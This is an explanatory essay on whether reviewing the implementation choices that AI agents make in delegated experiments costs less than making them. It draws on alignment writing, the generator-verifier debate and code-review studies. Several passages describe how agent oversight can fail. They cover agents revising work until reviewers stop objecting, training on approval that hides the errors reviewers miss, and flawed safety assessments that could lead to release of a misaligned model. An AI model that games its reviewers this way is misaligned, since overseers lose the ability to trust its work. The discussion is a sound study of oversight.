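# Whether checking an implementation choice is cheaper than making it

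## What an implementation choice is, and what checking one involves

An implementation choice is a decision that a study's instructions left open and that somebody had to settle in the code or the experiment design, such as the scoring rule, the sample size, or which records to drop. Empirical research has always involved many of these choices. A scientist who writes her own analysis makes each one herself and remembers at least roughly what she did. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, writing and running code, now do much of that work. A person who hands a research question to an agent sees the choices only afterwards, if at all, and she keeps control of the result only if checking them takes her much less work than making them would.

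*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for reviewing long agent runs, describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A researcher asks an agent why chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, improves accuracy on some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) but not on others. By the next morning, the agent has gone through more than 120 papers, generated 12 hypotheses, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. Along the way it narrowed six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discarded partly correct answers.

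### Choices, errors and silence

The researcher didn't specify models or scoring in the question, so the agent had to choose both. Either choice could be consequential, meaning that a reasonable alternative would change the study's conclusion. A hypothetical benchmark of ten problems with three parts each shows how the scoring threshold could matter. Answering directly, a model gets two parts right on every problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, it gets all three parts right on four problems and one part right on the other six. If only complete answers count, the model scores 0 out of 10 without chain of thought and 4 out of 10 with it, and the technique looks indispensable. If every correct part counts, the scores are 20 out of 30 and 18 out of 30, and the technique does slight harm.

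The choices in this example aren't mistakes. Strict scoring suits a task where a partly right answer is worthless, while partial credit suits a study of how far a model's reasoning gets. Code for either rule can be correct and pass every test, because software tests check whether code does what its author intended. The cut from six model families to two is even harder to detect from the results. If the four missing families respond differently to the technique, the results for the remaining two are still correct, but they cover only part of what the researcher asked about.

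An error, by contrast, is code that departs from what its author or the instructions intended. The same line of code can be an error or a choice, depending on the specification, the written statement of what the code or experiment is supposed to do. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI monitors that separates the two. In one part, they turned requirements into implementation choices by deleting them from a task document and leaving the code alone. For example, they removed a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and without that rule the ranking of the models under test can reverse. In another part, they introduced errors by changing the code and leaving the document alone, for instance by replacing exact match (an answer counts only if its wording agrees with the reference answer) with a measure of similar meaning. A researcher whom Suh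 and colleagues interviewed found by chance a sample size of 20 that should have been 2,000. That is an error if the plan gave the number, and a poor choice if the plan left it open.

A silent choice is an implementation choice that the person or agent who made it did not report. A single line in hours of log output hardly counts as a report, since a reader would have to know what to look for. A choice can also be silent without anyone intending to hide it. For example, an agent that accepts a software library's default setting may never have compared it with an alternative.

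Experiments on language models can involve many such choices. *Preregistration* means fixing a study's plan before seeing its data, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists what researchers would need to fix. The list includes the model family and version, the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is), the number of tokens or turns each condition gets, the tools, the placement of instructions, the method of averaging across runs, and the rules for excluding outliers. The paper focuses on researchers who adjust these after seeing preliminary results. But somebody has to settle every item even when no one is trying to get a particular result, and in a delegated study the agent usually does so.

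Experimental evidence suggests that defensible choices of this sort can determine an analysis's conclusion. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the estimation of cause and effect from data) analyse a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis contained four decisions with two defensible options each. For each decision, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then argued for it as well as it honestly could. Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favoured were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations; always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the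 time. The experiment shows that a policy recommendation can depend on coin flips even when the analysis contains no errors, though fifty people and one data set cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

### The four steps of a check

Checking a choice means noticing that somebody made one, understanding it, working out whether it changes the result, and deciding whether to accept it. The first three steps are close to Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which consists of noticing what happened, understanding its significance, and anticipating what may follow. The concept comes from research on how people supervise machines, and Sun and colleagues apply it to the oversight of agents. In the fourth step, the person uses her authority over the study.

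A second invented scenario from Suh and colleagues includes all four. Paul studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives a question along with passages fetched from a document collection. After working for an hour and a half, his agent reports with high confidence that the position of a passage in the model's input hurts performance more than irrelevant passages do. Paul opens the experiment behind this finding and sees that the agent scored answers by exact match.

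To notice that, he had to see the code and know that other ways of scoring exist. A reviewer who doesn't know of the alternatives sees only a scoring function. A reviewer also needs the specification to tell what it left open. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) points out that relevant decisions can be spread over plans, retries, tool calls and revisions of a file, each perhaps holding a different version of the same decision. Asking the agent for a summary helps a reviewer who already knows what she wants to ask about, but it helps much less if she is still trying to find out what to ask.

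Understanding a choice also requires knowing what the setting does to the data, what the alternatives were, and why the agent chose as it did. Paul considers exact match too restrictive for open-ended reasoning tasks, because a model can reason well and word its answer differently. He could judge this from his knowledge of the field. A recorded reason from the agent would have saved him some effort, but he would still have needed evidence for it, however confident the agent was.

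Paul still does not know whether the choice matters here. The reported difference could reflect the quality of the reasoning or only sensitivity to wording, and he cannot tell which by reading the code more closely. He needs the data and a way to try the alternative, or a good argument that the alternative would make no difference. He happens to have a comparison, because another experiment in the same run used a different kind of scoring and found a smaller effect. Without it, he would have had to rerun the study or ask the agent to. Choices can also interact, so two settings that look harmless when varied one at a time can shift the result when varied together.

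Paul decides that position is worth pursuing but that the size of its effect is unresolved. To decide this he needs the research goal and a standard of evidence, and he can't get either from the code. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, participants had much of the earlier work done for them because the agent argued openly for one of two options. They could still have chosen the other option but mostly did not, so showing people a choice does not guarantee that they will decide it independently.

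Not every check needs all four steps. If an agent has let test data leak into training, the reviewer can reject the result without computing how much the leak inflated it. If the alternative scoring rule gives the same answer, the reviewer has nothing left to decide. No reviewer can fully check every choice, so she has to pick which ones to check. Knowing the size of each choice's effect would help her most, but she learns that only at the third step. According to *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, one of the field's open problems is that people must often set priorities before they understand the consequences.

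### Why delegation makes this pressing

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the trial with the 50 analysts, describes the usual assumption about delegated work, which is that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions. This assumption holds only to the extent that the decisions can be separated from the code.

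Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that one can. They write about alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and argue more broadly that automating it could produce misleading safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria on which experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. In the early stage of automation, people set targets and research directions, and agents carry out tasks that look crisp but contain many judgement calls. Their example is automated red teaming, in which an agent searches for situations that make another AI model misbehave. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did in it, and how to present the results.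 If the agent builds environments in which the model has nothing to gain by deceiving anyone, it will probably find little deception. The person who set the direction and asked for the test will read the low number as good news, even though the agent's choice of environment determined what that number could mean.

This division of labour is already common at the companies that build the most capable models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging as of November 2026, while people there and at its competitors still set the higher-level directions and made the major decisions to proceed or stop. It also puts the share of internal agent activity that people review at less than 0.01%. That figure comes mainly from monitoring for harmful behaviour, so it is poor evidence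 of how closely researchers read their own experiments, but it does rule out that people review most of what agents do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which people delegated most of the work to agents, who studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week.

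### Two meanings of "cheaper"

Whether checking a choice takes less time than making it depends on what "making it" covers. If it covers only the moment's thought that went into the choice, checking nearly always takes longer. A person or an agent can write exact match into a scoring function in a few seconds, and Paul spent longer than that just finding the line. But checking nearly always takes less time if "making it" means doing the whole job oneself, which includes reading the papers, writing the code, running and debugging the experiments, and settling the choices along the way.

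Reviewing a run can take much less time than doing the study yourself, even if checking each choice takes longer than making it. Suppose a run contains 60 choices that deserve a look, and each took a minute's thought to make and takes 15 minutes to check. The review takes 15 hours. If the researcher would have needed three 40-hour weeks to do the study alone, reviewing it takes an eighth as long, although each check takes 15 times as long as the ​thought behind the choice. One person may call this review easy and another call it a burden because they are comparing the same 15 hours with different things, and this accounts for much of the disagreement about checking.

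Comparing review with doing the whole job is the right way to decide whether to delegate at all, but it is a weaker guide once delegation is routine. Anthropic says that doing the work "now costs almost nothing in human time" and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. If the researcher has ten such runs a week, her reviews add up to 150 hours, which is more than she can complete, even though each review takes far less time than doing the study herself.

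A person who writes the scoring function herself has also done part of the work of checking it, because she knows the surrounding code and has probably noticed that she is making a choice. A reviewer has to learn that context separately, but she can reuse it for all the choices in one run, so the first check takes more work than the tenth. How much context she needs depends on whether she can judge a choice without reconstructing the work that led to it.

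## The argument that checking is easier, and where it fails

People who expect a reviewer to judge choices without redoing the work usually rely on the general claim that judging work is easier than doing it well. This difference in difficulty is called the generator-verifier gap. If the gap is wide for nearly every task, a researcher can hand her experiments to agents and keep control by reviewing their work. The claim has good support in computer science and daily life, but it holds less well for choices inside an experiment.

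### The case for a gap

The mathematical version of the argument concerns NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some setting of those variables. The evidence is a setting that makes it true. A computer can check one setting in a single pass through the formula, but there are 2ⁿ settings, which for 60 variables is more than a billion billion. Some algorithms avoid most of that search on many formulas, but nobody has found one that is quick on all of them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without such evidence. Most specialists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved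 it. If they are right, then for some problems checking an answer is quick but finding one is not.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar point about ordinary tasks. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also gives examples where checking takes as long as doing the task, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Checking someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and much experiment code is data processing.

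People can make checking easier still by preparing for it. Writing an answer key, or a set of test cases that covers a program well, takes work once, and each later check then takes seconds. Wei thinks ease of checking also determines what AI developers can train models to do. Training is easiest when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when a check is fast, accurate, easy to run many times at once, and able to rank solutions by quality. If training improves agents most at what a program can check, the faults left for reviewers to find will tend to be ones that no program checks for. These often include an unsuitable scoring rule.

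Alignment researchers care about the gap between making and checking because many of them hope to automate their own field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People would then need to get good research out of such a system instead of solving the whole problem themselves, and that is much easier if they can recognise good research.

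How well people must recognise a good proposal depends on what "easier to evaluate than to generate" means. On a strong reading, people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting a good proposal does less harm, because the AI can always produce more. If the strong reading were true, training an AI on human approval might be enough. On a weak reading, a person is better at judging proposals than at writing them, given the same AI assistance for both. The weak reading is far more plausible, but even if it is true, people could still accept bad work fairly often.

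The difference between the two readings can be large for a single study. Suppose an agent's run contains five consequential choices that the researcher would reject if she understood them, and she independently has an 80% chance of catching each one. Reviewing the run may take her a tenth of the time the study would have taken, so the weak reading holds. But she catches all five choices only 33% of the time, and otherwise she signs off on a study that still contains at least one she would have rejected.

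### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking is generally easier than solving. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument that checking is easier than solving within NP covers only problems already defined as easy to check. We can't infer from it how many of the tasks people want to delegate are of that kind.

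He adds a task that is easier to do than to check. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, because it can just print one word and stop. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The standard proof assumes that such a method exists, as a program H. A programmer could then write a program D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to determine whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output says it will do. H is wrong in either case, so no such method exists.

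One reply is that a reviewer only has to judge the program in front of her, so she doesn't need a method that works for all programs. If the program contains no loops and no function that calls itself, she can see that it halts. If she can't tell, she can send it back. A commenter under Wentworth's post compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is too close to six inches to measure easily, the customer can ask for a taller one. Another commenter would require a proof with the program and return any proof that was too hard to follow.

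The reply deals with the halting example, but the same discussion contains a single case that is easy to make and hard to check, a semiprime, which is the product of two prime numbers. A computer can multiply two very large primes instantly, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to be sure it is a semiprime. If the author also supplies the two primes, the check becomes easy again. What a reviewer receives can therefore matter as much as the kind of task. An agent that returns only a table of results leaves the reviewer in a similar position to the person who sees only the product. The agent can make the check easier by also saving its raw outputs, listing the scoring rules it considered and giving its reason for choosing one.

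Some claims can't be confirmed by checking a single example. A critic can show that a choice is consequential by finding one reasonable alternative that changes the conclusion, and a reviewer can confirm it by running that alternative. Showing that no reasonable combination of alternatives changes the conclusion requires ruling all of them out, and ten choices with two options each have 1,024 combinations. The same difference came up when the commenters discussed software security. One said that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole but easy to confirm a correct report of one, so AI systems could look for holes while people confirmed them. This commenter had looked at some results of a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour, and laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. Another asked how the process would end, since fixing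 one hole after another doesn't establish that none is left. AI critics could similarly help a researcher by making it easy to confirm that a particular choice is bad, but she would still need some other reason to trust the choices they did not flag.

The analogies with NP and halting are also limited because they involve questions that have definite answers, such as whether a number is a semiprime, even when nobody can find those answers in practice. More computing power would not settle whether exact match is the right way to score a study of reasoning, because someone first has to decide what should count as a good response. Formal verification, in which software proves that code meets a specification, has this difficulty in practice. Someone must first express what they want in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code.

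In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces a wide difference in outlook between himself and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, which would make delegation widely viable, though he doesn't claim to state the view as Christiano would. Wentworth himself thinks that almost anything has some properties that are easy to check, but that these seldom include all the properties that matter. For example, a buyer can tell at once that a chair holds her weight, but she may take a long time to connect a sore neck with how her chair, desk and screen are set up.

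The usual argument that checking is easier is fair for goods such as chairs, but experiments are different. People use many things they couldn't have made, and they don't need to check everything about a chair as long as they can sit on it. A researcher can easily see that a script runs, reads the right file and prints a plausible table. But she can't tell by looking at the table whether its numbers measure what she wanted to know, which is the main thing she needs from the experiment.

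Writing can also be easier than reading because an author can keep to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author used. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that people need to understand a system better when they work on it with AI than when they work without it. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand won't get far until she understands it, but an agent can give her a working change before she does.

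### Where experiment code belongs

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a definite metric improved, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Physics and biology are typical examples, and Carlsmith includes mathematics because its evaluation methods are strong. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people have no experiments or proofs and can only think the question through. Carlsmith finds humanity's record of agreement and progress much weaker there. He places a lot of alignment research in normal science, which is one reason he is fairly optimistic about automating it.

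A single delegated experiment can raise questions from all of these domains. Whether chain-of-thought prompting raised the score is a question about a number. Whether exact match was a suitable way to score the answers is a question of normal science, which a researcher can investigate by reading some of the answers it rejected. In a study of whether models deceive their users, deciding what counts as deception is partly conceptual. The number can go up under a good definition or a bad one, so being able to read it easily doesn't mean the choice of definition is easy to check.

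Bowkis and colleagues give writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task, alongside proving a mathematical result. But they also find that such tasks involve judgement calls, which fits badly with that label. Code for a programming contest is crisp because the organisers supply tests that determine whether a solution is right. Experiment code may look similar, but it usually comes without such tests.

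No specification states every requirement. This weakens one possible defense of the classification, which is that the researcher supplies a specification instead and that comparing code with it is clear-cut. People tend to describe security, speed and reliability only in general terms, and they can't settle the trade-offs among them without looking at the design. In research, some requirements emerge only once the data arrive, because they depend on rare categories, unstable calculations or unexpected results.

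Suppose a specification asks which of two detectors of deceptive transcripts is more accurate, and the data turn out to contain 50 deceptive transcripts and 950 honest ones. Detector A flags nothing. Detector B finds 40 of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 60 honest ones. A is more accurate overall, since it classifies 95% of the transcripts correctly and B classifies 93%. But if the code computes accuracy separately for deceptive and honest transcripts and averages the two, B scores 87% and A scores 50%. A detector that never flags anything is useless, so the researcher would have asked for the second measure if she had known how rare deception would be. A good programmer would have asked her which measure she wanted, but an agent that follows the specification literally might not ask.

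Judging whether experiment code is faithful to its specification is therefore often a fuzzy task too, unless someone can write the requirements formally, as mathematicians can for a proof checker such as Lean. Few empirical studies allow this. Comparing the code with the specification can expose an error, but where the specification left a choice open, the comparison can at most help a reviewer notice the choice, not decide whether it was right. She cannot settle that from the agent's documentation either, because the agent's description of its own code is not independent evidence that the code does what the researcher needs.

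A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people reliably recognise a bus in a picture, even though they would struggle to specify what makes the answer correct. They reserve the label "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some implementation choices are as easy to check as the bus picture. A researcher who sees that a scorer rejected "12 km" because the answer key had "12 kilometres" can recognise the mistake without a general definition of correctness. Deciding how much an artificial test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use is much closer to being hard to supervise, because experts can share the same mistaken view.

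Reviewers normally have some evidence about the author as well as the work. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose review would catch an employee's honest bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones. The employer can rely on the review if there is good reason to believe the employee is honest. People often have good reason to trust a colleague, but may have less evidence that an agent is honest. Agents can also make unfamiliar kinds of honest mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer used to human mistakes may not look for it.

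### Whether later work exposes bad choices

A researcher might still expect bad choices to come to light as the work goes on, since science has often corrected itself this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, argue that iteration works well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, but less well in fields such as psychology.

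Software developers also rely on results to reveal mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change to a program. In another post, Willison (2026) quotes Paul Dix on a project in which AI wrote a million lines of code and refined them over a couple of months into reliable software that runs on millions of developers' machines. The checking was possible because the program already existed in another programming language, and any difference in behaviour between the two versions pointed to something to investigate. Some people dismissed the feat for that reason. Dix thinks they underrate it, and he may well be right about what AI can do. But an experiment has no earlier version that already contains the right answer, or there would be little reason to run it.

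What usually sends a researcher back to her code is an unwelcome surprise. Consider an experiment in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as in the project that Anthropic delegated to agents. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score under weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

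Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60 and the strong model could reach 80. With technique A, the strong model's true score is 70, a PGR of 0.5. With technique B, it is 74, a PGR of 0.7. But the scoring code has a bug that marks some badly formatted answers as correct. Technique A produces many of these, so its measured score is 76 and its measured PGR is 0.8. Technique B produces none and stays at 0.7. The team adopts A and drops B. Its automatic tests all pass, because they check how data moves through the program and not how the scorer handles badly formatted answers. The team has the high PGR it hoped for, so nobody has much reason to look at B again.

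If the bug had marked correct answers as wrong, Technique A might have scored 62, a PGR of 0.1, and someone who expected about 0.5 would probably have looked for the cause. So iteration tends to remove mistakes that spoil a wanted result and leave those that produce it. Mistakes that lower a score can also survive when an unfashionable technique fails as everyone expected, because people may not ask whether the code was at fault. This is a conjecture about researchers' motives, but one can test it by giving reviewers the same flawed code with expected or unexpected results.

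Selecting the best result makes the problem worse. If 20 techniques are equally good and a scoring bug inflates the results of two of them, those two take the top two places. Trying more techniques with the same scorer makes it more likely that the winner is one whose score the bug inflated. A defensible scoring choice can have the same effect. If a lenient rule for partly correct answers happens to favour technique A, it can put A first, and a search for bugs won't catch this because the rule isn't a bug.

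Agents may strengthen this tendency. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to people, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The same can happen within a single project if an agent revises its work until the reviewer stops objecting. This removes the problems she can see, but her approval is then weak evidence that there are no others. Repeating the study with a second agent is only a limited check, because agents that share a model and training data may make the same choice for the same reason. If agents begin to design metrics as well as improve scores on them, a flaw in a metric will carry over into every later study that uses it.

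Iteration also takes time, and its value depends on what people do with a result in the meantime. A team that picks the wrong prompting technique may lose a few weeks before a later experiment shows the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer might rely on an overly optimistic safety assessment and release a misaligned AI. By the time anyone finds the mistake, it could be too late to prevent catastrophic harm.

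### When the gap should hold

A researcher can often tell in advance whether a particular choice will be easy to check, and can sometimes make it easier. Stating a criterion before the results come in helps a great deal. Suppose the plan for the chain-of-thought study had defined an answer as correct if a teacher would give it full marks, whatever its wording. A reviewer could then read twenty of the answers that exact match rejected and see within minutes whether any were correct. Without such a criterion, she would first have to work out which answers the study should count as correct. Writing the criterion is an example of the preparation Wei recommends, although a researcher can only do it for choices she foresees.

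Checking is also easier when the effect of the choice is local. A scoring rule operates after the model has answered, so a reviewer only has to check the step that turns answers into scores. But a change to the model's instructions can alter the answers, their length, how many hit a limit and how many the scorer fails to read, so a reviewer has to follow it through most of the code.

The last condition is that testing the alternative takes little work. If the agent saved its outputs, a reviewer can quickly apply a different text-matching rule to 1,000 answers without generating new ones. Restoring the four model families that the agent dropped would mean running the experiments on all four. If each family needs the same compute, that is twice the compute of the original work on two. Sometimes arithmetic can replace the test. For a success rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about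 22 percentage points with a sample of 20 and about 2 points with a sample of 2,000. A reviewer who needs to detect a difference of five points can reject the smaller sample without collecting the larger one.

These conditions can help only after the reviewer has noticed the choice, and some of the most important choices meet none of them. One example is the choice of test environment in automated red teaming. Experts may not agree on what would make the environment realistic, and the environment affects everything the agent measures. To find out whether a different environment would have changed the conclusion, the reviewer has to design one, have it built, and run the model again, which is much of the work she delegated.

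## What code review catches in ordinary software, and where attention gives out

A reviewer has to notice a choice before she can judge it. The longest record of what people notice in each other's code comes from ordinary software, where programmers have reviewed one another's work systematically since the 1970s and researchers have counted what the reviewers caught and missed. Almost all of this evidence concerns errors, so it probably overstates how well reviewers would notice choices. Someone who overlooks a line that is plainly wrong is unlikely to stop at one that is only debatable.

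### From inspection meetings to pull requests

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. The practice began as a formal procedure at IBM in 1976, when Fagan proposed inspections with well-defined roles and a system for recording errors in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) describe how an inspection worked in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. A trained moderator led a small team that included the program's designer, its coder and its tester. After an overview, the members prepared individually, then met to go through the code with a written checklist and record each defect. The coder fixed the defects, and someone had to verify the fixes before the code moved on.

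The best-known result comes from Fagan's work, which *Inspect Code* (Yoakum, 2019) briefly summarizes. Inspection accounted for as much as 82% of all the errors found, took about 15% of development resources, and cut the total cost of development by 25 to 30%. Another common version of the result is that inspection found 38 errors per thousand lines and unit tests, which run small parts of a program separately, found 8. The two versions roughly agree, since 38 is about 83% of the combined 46.

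The 82% is inspection's share of the errors that were found, not of all the errors in the code. If the code had contained another 20 errors per thousand lines that nobody found, inspection would have caught 38 out of 66, or 58%. The comparison with testing also favours inspection because inspection came first, so the tests could find only what the inspectors had missed. At IBM, inspection found almost five times as many errors as testing did, but other organisations saw a smaller lead. At NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, it found 20 to 60% more, according to IfSQ's *Inspection catches 60% more errors than testing*, a summary of research from 1987.

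Gathering several people to review each piece of code in person is slow, and later research cast doubt on whether the meetings were worthwhile. Kamalı and colleagues recount that Votta found reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, and that Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Open-source contributors, who often lived far apart, reviewed each other's changes by email, and web-based tools later replaced the emails.

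Davila and Nunes (2021) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* that the modern form has no strict rules. An author submits a change with a description, often as a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the project's shared code. A review tool shows the new lines next to the old ones. One or more colleagues read the change when they have time, comment on particular lines, and then accept it, reject it or ask for more work. They usually finish within hours or a day. Because this process doesn't require a moderator, a meeting or a checklist, we can't assume the IBM figures apply to it.

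The lighter process also gives reviewers something different from what they expect. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main motive for reviewing, but the reviews were "less about defects than expected".

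Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite a finding by Siy and colleagues that 75% of the defects detected in review make code harder to develop further but don't make it work incorrectly now. For example, a misleading variable name doesn't affect the program's output, but the next programmer may misread it and introduce an error.

This figure covers only what reviewers find, so it doesn't measure how many functional errors they miss. Many projects run automated tests before anyone reviews a change, and those tests may already have caught the functional errors that were easiest to find. Still, a researcher who asks a colleague to review an agent's experiment in the usual way could get many sensible comments about names and structure, none of which affects the result.

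### Whether more review means fewer defects later

If review prevents defects, we might expect more thoroughly reviewed code to have fewer of them after release. McIntosh and colleagues reported such links in an earlier study. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with the original data from Qt, a large software project, and then applied the same method to Google Chrome.

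The researchers counted the defects reported in each directory of the code between one release and the next, then built statistical models to predict these counts from two groups of measures. The first described the code and its history, including its size, how much of it had changed recently, how many people had worked on it and how many defects they had already fixed. The second described the reviews, including the length of the discussion, the number of changes that nobody discussed, the number that only the author approved, and the number reviewed faster than 200 lines an hour.

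The review measures barely improved the model. For one release of Qt, it explained 62% of the variation in defects with them and 61% without them. For the next release, the figures were 66% and 64%. Individual measures were also unreliable. The typical length of discussion was among the more influential measures in both Qt releases but made no significant difference in Chrome.

Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which measures depend directly on which others. When they combined the data from all releases, three measures were directly linked to later defects: the number of earlier defects, the size of the code, and the number of people who each contributed only a small part of it. The review measures were linked only indirectly. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more.

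These results don't show that review is useless. Chrome's developers must review every change, so the Chrome data can't show what would happen without review. People may also review risky code more often. In one Chrome release, 70% of the directories with 36 or more reviews had a defect after release, compared with 18% of those with fewer than ten. This is probably because code that changes often gets both more reviews and more defects, which could hide a real benefit from review.

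The study weakens the case for treating visible review activity as evidence of quality. If a team can show that three people read an agent's code and discussed it for a week, but not what those people were able to notice, the record is weak evidence that the code is sound.

### Which faults get past reviewers

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied code reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one.

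They found the successful reviews by searching the comments on more than 400,000 changes for security-related words and checking the matches by hand. For the failures, they traced 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker back to the changes that introduced them. Because the two groups came from separate searches, 516 out of 890 is not the reviewers' catch rate. The data are useful for comparing types of defect, and the differences between types are very large.

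| Type of security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at once | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory buffer | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Inadequate access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
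| Inadequate checks on input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 5% |

A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function by its name. The function strcpy in the programming language C, for instance, copies text without checking that it fits in the space available, so an experienced C programmer will stop whenever she sees it. Using a resource after its release is much harder to spot, because the line that uses it can look normal and she has to know what some other part of the program did earlier. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tended to catch defects they could identify from a few lines of context, and to miss those that required running the code or understanding a larger part of it.

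The way they collected the reviews probably exaggerates the contrast. Their search terms included "strcpy", "race" and "overflow", which made successful reviews of some types especially easy to find. A dangerous function that reviewers missed might also never have caused a reported problem. But these two effects are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 95% and 5%.

The researchers also modelled which features of a review predicted whether it caught a defect. The strongest predictor was the number of directories the change touched, and reviewers missed defects more often when that number was higher. They did better on changes meant to fix a bug, perhaps because people look at those more carefully. Surprisingly, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a defect.

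Implementation choices vary in the same way. An agent might set the model's temperature in one line that anyone familiar with language models would recognise. Or it might decide how to treat incomplete answers through several lines in different files, none of which looks like such a decision. The Chromium results suggest that a reviewer will do far better with the first kind of choice.

### Where attention gives out

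The simplest limit is the amount of code, because a reviewer with more files to read has less attention for each one. In data from 182 software projects, Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The reductions compound, so ten additional files lower the odds by about 60%. If half the files in a small pull request received comments, only about 29% would in a pull request with ten more files.

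Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and have nothing to add. But experiments support the same conclusion. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli that reviewers perform significantly better on small changes than on longer and more complex ones.

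#### Working memory

Some faults are hard to find even in a short change because they are spread over several places, so a reviewer has to remember one piece of code while reading another. Working memory, which holds information during a task, has a limited capacity that differs from person to person. Baum and colleagues tested whether this capacity is related to performance in code review. According to *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), people with more working memory capacity were better at finding faults spread over several places, while the link with other kinds of fault was weak.

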